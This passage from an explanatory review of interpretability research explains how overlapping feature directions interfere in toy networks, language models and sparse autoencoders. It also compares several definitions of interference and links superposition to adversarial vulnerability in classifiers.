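The 2022 formula for interference covers inputs with one active feature. The errors are different when two overlapping features are active together, and *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) treated the two cases separately. Alternating interference occurs when feature A is present and feature B is absent, so B's reading should stay at zero. Simultaneous interference occurs when both are present, and each should be read at its own strength. The terms come from Nanda's forum post *200 COP in MI Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition*.

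The pentagon with longer directions and a bias of −0.447 shows the difference. It has no alternating interference when only one feature is at 1. But when two features 144 degrees apart are both at 1, each one's reading is 1.447 from itself, minus 1.171 from the other feature and 0.447 from the bias. The ReLU turns the result, −0.171, into 0. The feature between them gets 0.447 from each and loses 0.447 to the bias, so it reads 0.447. As in the pentagon with directions of length 1, the only positive reading is for a feature that is absent. If two neighbours are both at 1, each reads 1.447, which is nearly 45% too high.

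Such errors matter less as features become rarer. If two independent features each occur with probability p, exactly one is present with a probability of about 2p, and both with probability p². Gurnee and colleagues add that the benefit of storing a feature is proportional to p. As features become rarer, the harm from alternating interference therefore shrinks at the same rate as this benefit, while the harm from simultaneous interference shrinks faster. They conclude that simultaneous interference mostly determines whether a network uses superposition.

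Phrases are an extreme case of features that do not occur together, because "social security" and "prime factors" cannot both end at the same word. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that detect such phrases in Pythia, a family of open language models. In the early layers they found neurons that responded to "social security" but mostly not to either word alone. Each also responded to many unrelated phrases. The summed activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination they observed. Properties of a whole text, such as being in French, can occur alongside almost anything, and these seemed to have dedicated neurons. This fits the argument about simultaneous interference, though the researchers could not rule out that the "French" neurons also respond to something very rare.

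### Interference weights

Both kinds of interference are errors on particular inputs. In July 2025 Olah and colleagues studied the connections between features, which stay the same whatever the input. The toy model multiplies its input by W and then by Wᵀ, which is the same as multiplying once by the matrix WᵀW. Each entry in that matrix is a virtual weight, a direct connection from one feature to another. To copy five features, a network needs only five connections, one from each feature to itself. The pentagon has 25, and the other 20 exist only because the directions overlap.

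To test whether a connection is useful, Olah and colleagues set it to zero and measured the change in the loss. In the scaled pentagon, the connection from feature 3 to feature 1 is −1.171. With that connection set to zero, the output for feature 1 is 1.447 − 0.447 = 1 when both features are active, which is correct, and still 0 when only feature 3 is active. The network would be more accurate without this connection. But training cannot remove it without affecting others, because all 25 connections come from ten numbers, two for each direction, and changing one of those numbers changes several connections.

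Their first experiment had 100 features in 20 dimensions, with each feature active on 2 percent of inputs. They trained the network twice from different random starting points. The useful connections were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. The researchers had seen a similar pattern in a one-layer language model in 2023. The resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems, because they stopped training the toy model early to make it behave more like the language model.

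In this toy model the useful connections are large, so a researcher could discard the small ones. That would not have worked in the language model. One of its features detected base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, and some of that feature's useful connections were no larger than its interference weights. Olah and colleagues reproduced the problem in a network with 128 features in 16 dimensions. This network had to imitate a random set of connections with strengths between 0 and 1, rather than copy its input. Some useful connections were weak, so a cut-off by size would have removed them while keeping strong interference weights. A 2026 follow-up in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes the reverse problem, in which large virtual weights join components that never interact on real data.

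Testing every connection by its effect on the loss takes too much computation for a large model. Anthropic's tools were already extracting tens of millions of features, and ten million features have 100 trillion possible connections. Olah and colleagues therefore tried indicators that take less computation, such as a connection's average effect on the feature it leads to. The follow-up in the Transformer Circuits Thread combines the two approaches by estimating the "effectiveness" of every weight (how much it affects what the model computes) and measuring "helpfulness" (its effect on the loss) for only a subset of them.

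Olah and colleagues think that interference weights may be the main obstacle to analysing a whole model at once. Researchers can already trace why a model gave a particular answer to a particular prompt. Predicting its behaviour on any prompt would require reading the model's connections, where the useful ones are mixed with interference weights. But they call their note "very preliminary". They think alignment researchers can probably ignore interference weights once they have identified them, but are not fully convinced.

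### When overlap helps

In all this work, interference is harmful. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, showed that it can improve a network's readings when features tend to occur together. For example, two features that are always present together at equal strength can be stored in a single dimension with a weight of 0.707 each. Each feature then adds 0.5 to its own reading and 0.5 to the other's, so when both are at 1, both read 1. Half of each correct reading is interference, and the network needs no ReLU. McGrath's "confused feature" arrangement has almost the same weights, but its features are independent, so one can be at 1 while the other is at 0, and both then read about 0.5.

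For a network without a ReLU, the general condition is that the features vary together so closely that m patterns account for all their variation, where m is the number of dimensions. When this holds, the interference in feature i's reading is exactly (1 − |W_i|²)x_i, the part of x_i that the feature's own contribution leaves out. Real text meets the condition only approximately.

Prieto and colleagues tested the idea by training the 2022 toy model on text from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs. With 1,000 dimensions, the network arranged the months in a circle and lined up "Christmas" with the months it tends to appear with. When a passage contained both "December" and "Christmas", "December" raised the reading for "Christmas". When all twelve months appeared, their effects on "Christmas"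 nearly cancelled out.

A network that uses interference in some passages can still filter it out in others with its ReLU. For example, the network reconstructed "Beatles" very poorly when it was the only word in the input, but the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81 percent of the test passages that contained it. When related words appear without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias suppress the false reading.

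Networks are more likely to use interference in this way when they have few dimensions or when training penalizes large weights. Filtering needs larger weights. Each stored feature must have a direction of length about 1, so the squared lengths add up to roughly the number of features, whereas they add up to only the number of dimensions if the network relies on shared patterns. Prieto and colleagues saw this switch in a small test with 12 features, each correlated with its neighbours in a cycle. With fewer than six dimensions the ReLU network placed the features in a circle, and with six to ten it placed them in opposite pairs, which rely on the ReLU. The word experiment is good evidence that real correlations can produce helpful overlap, but its network only has to reproduce a list of words, while a language model also has to compute new features from those it stores.

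### How often features meet

Two directions can overlap heavily without ever being active together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, therefore defined the effective interference between two features as

I = overlap × co-activation frequency × magnitude

The frequency is the share of inputs on which both features are active, and the magnitude is the average product of their strengths on those inputs. Suppose two pairs of features each have a magnitude of 1. The first pair has an overlap of 0.5 and is active together on 0.1 percent of inputs, so its effective interference is 0.0005. The second pair has a tenth of the overlap, 0.05, but is active together on 20 percent of inputs, so its effective interference is 0.01, twenty times as high.

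Costa and Tolooshams measured this in sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild an activation vector from a few directions in a large learned dictionary. They trained theirs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with 16,384 directions and a target of 40 active at a time. As they trained the most restricted versions, the total squared overlap between directions rose, while squared effective interference peaked and then fell. Training moved directions that were often active together towards right angles and let others overlap. Someone who measured only the overlap would have concluded that interference was getting worse.

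The less restricted versions kept more positive overlap between directions that were often active together. In the versions that used one set of directions to detect features and another to rebuild the vector, interactions between features amounted to about 40 to 50 percent of the "reconstruction energy", the average squared length of the rebuilt vector. Positive and negative interactions partly cancelled, so their net contribution was about 15 to 25 percent.

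Costa and Tolooshams call positive interactions "constructive", but they warn that this does not mean beneficial. If two directions of length 1 overlap by 0.5 and both features have strength 1, the reconstructed vector has a squared length of 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3, compared with 2 if the directions were at right angles. Whether the longer vector is better depends on the activation vector it is supposed to match. For Prieto and colleagues, however, constructive interference helps restore a feature's true value. They could check this because they knew which words were in each passage. Costa and Tolooshams worked with features the autoencoder had found, and a different autoencoder could divide the same activations differently.

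### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network err. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* develops the 2022 idea that interference makes such attacks easier, and explains why a negative bias offers little protection. The bias can remove the interference from ordinary inputs, but not the larger total that an attacker can build up. If 100 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1, raising each by 0.05 adds 0.5 to the target's reading, enough to overcome the bias of −0.447 in the scaled pentagon.

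In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) worked out the best attack on a simple linear classifier with more classes than dimensions. To turn class j into class k, the attacker changes each input in proportion to the dot product of that input's class direction with w_k − w_j, where w_j and w_k are the directions for classes j and k. If all the directions were at right angles, only the inputs for those two classes would change. Because the directions overlap, the attacker can also use inputs that belong to unrelated classes.

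Stevinson and colleagues compared this prediction with attacks found by a standard search method. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. Such close agreement is partly to be expected, because the search follows the slope of the loss and the formula describes almost the same slope. The transfer results are more informative. As different networks arranged their features more similarly, the share of attacks made for one network that also worked on another rose from 5 to 98 percent. Attacks on image classifiers with a narrow layer added near the end also had the predicted structure. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but networks can be vulnerable without it.

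Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that training a network to resist attacks does not always reduce superposition, although we would expect it to if superposition were the main cause of vulnerability. They estimated the number of features from how evenly activation was spread over a sparse autoencoder's directions, so that an even spread over 50 directions counts as 50 features. When the network had two classes to tell apart, the training increased the number of features by as much as a factor of two. With ten classes it cut the number by up to 60 percent, and wider networks were more likely to gain features. These results don't show that interference is harmless, because the count ignores how much the directions overlap, and a wide network may have room to add features with little interference.

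In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) studied toy networks in which training against attacks did reduce superposition. The networks had 100 features and 20 dimensions, and in one experiment 30 features were strong and 70 were weak. Networks trained against attacks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity, even at the two where ordinary training kept all 100. But the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the attack, at its stated size, was several times larger than any weak feature could be. This made the weak features very hard to defend, and it's unclear whether a network trained on real images would separate strong features from weak ones so exactly.

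### Disagreement over the definition

Elimadi credits Elhage and colleagues with a purely geometric definition, in which two features interfere whenever their directions are not at right angles. This is close to the sum of squared overlaps in their formula for a linear network. But that sum is part of a loss, where the effect of an overlap also depends on the features' importance and, in the network with a ReLU, on the bias and the overlap's sign. For example, two features with opposite directions can add nothing to the loss in the ReLU network, even though their directions are as far from a right angle as possible. Elimadi also treats positive overlaps as the harmful ones, but sums overlaps without squaring them, so positive and negative ones can cancel.

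Other work uses the word in both senses. Stevinson and colleagues list "interference" as one of the conditions for superposition, meaning that at least two directions overlap. Later they use it for the amount that other active features add to a reading, which is also how Shi and colleagues define it. The scaled pentagon always has interference under the first definition, but it has none under the second when the input is empty.

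For two features 144 degrees apart in the scaled pentagon, the different measures give these results:

| What is measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Overlap of the two directions | −1.171 |
| False reading of one when only the other is at 1 | 0 |
| Error in each reading when both are at 1 | −1 |
| Contribution to the 2022 loss for lone features at 1 | 0 |
| Virtual weight between them | −1.171, and removing it lowers the loss |
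| Effective interference | −0.003 |

The last figure assumes that the features are independent and that each equals 1 on 5 percent of inputs and 0 on the rest. With the same directions, their effective interference would be zero if they never occurred together and −0.059, about twenty times the last figure, if they always did.
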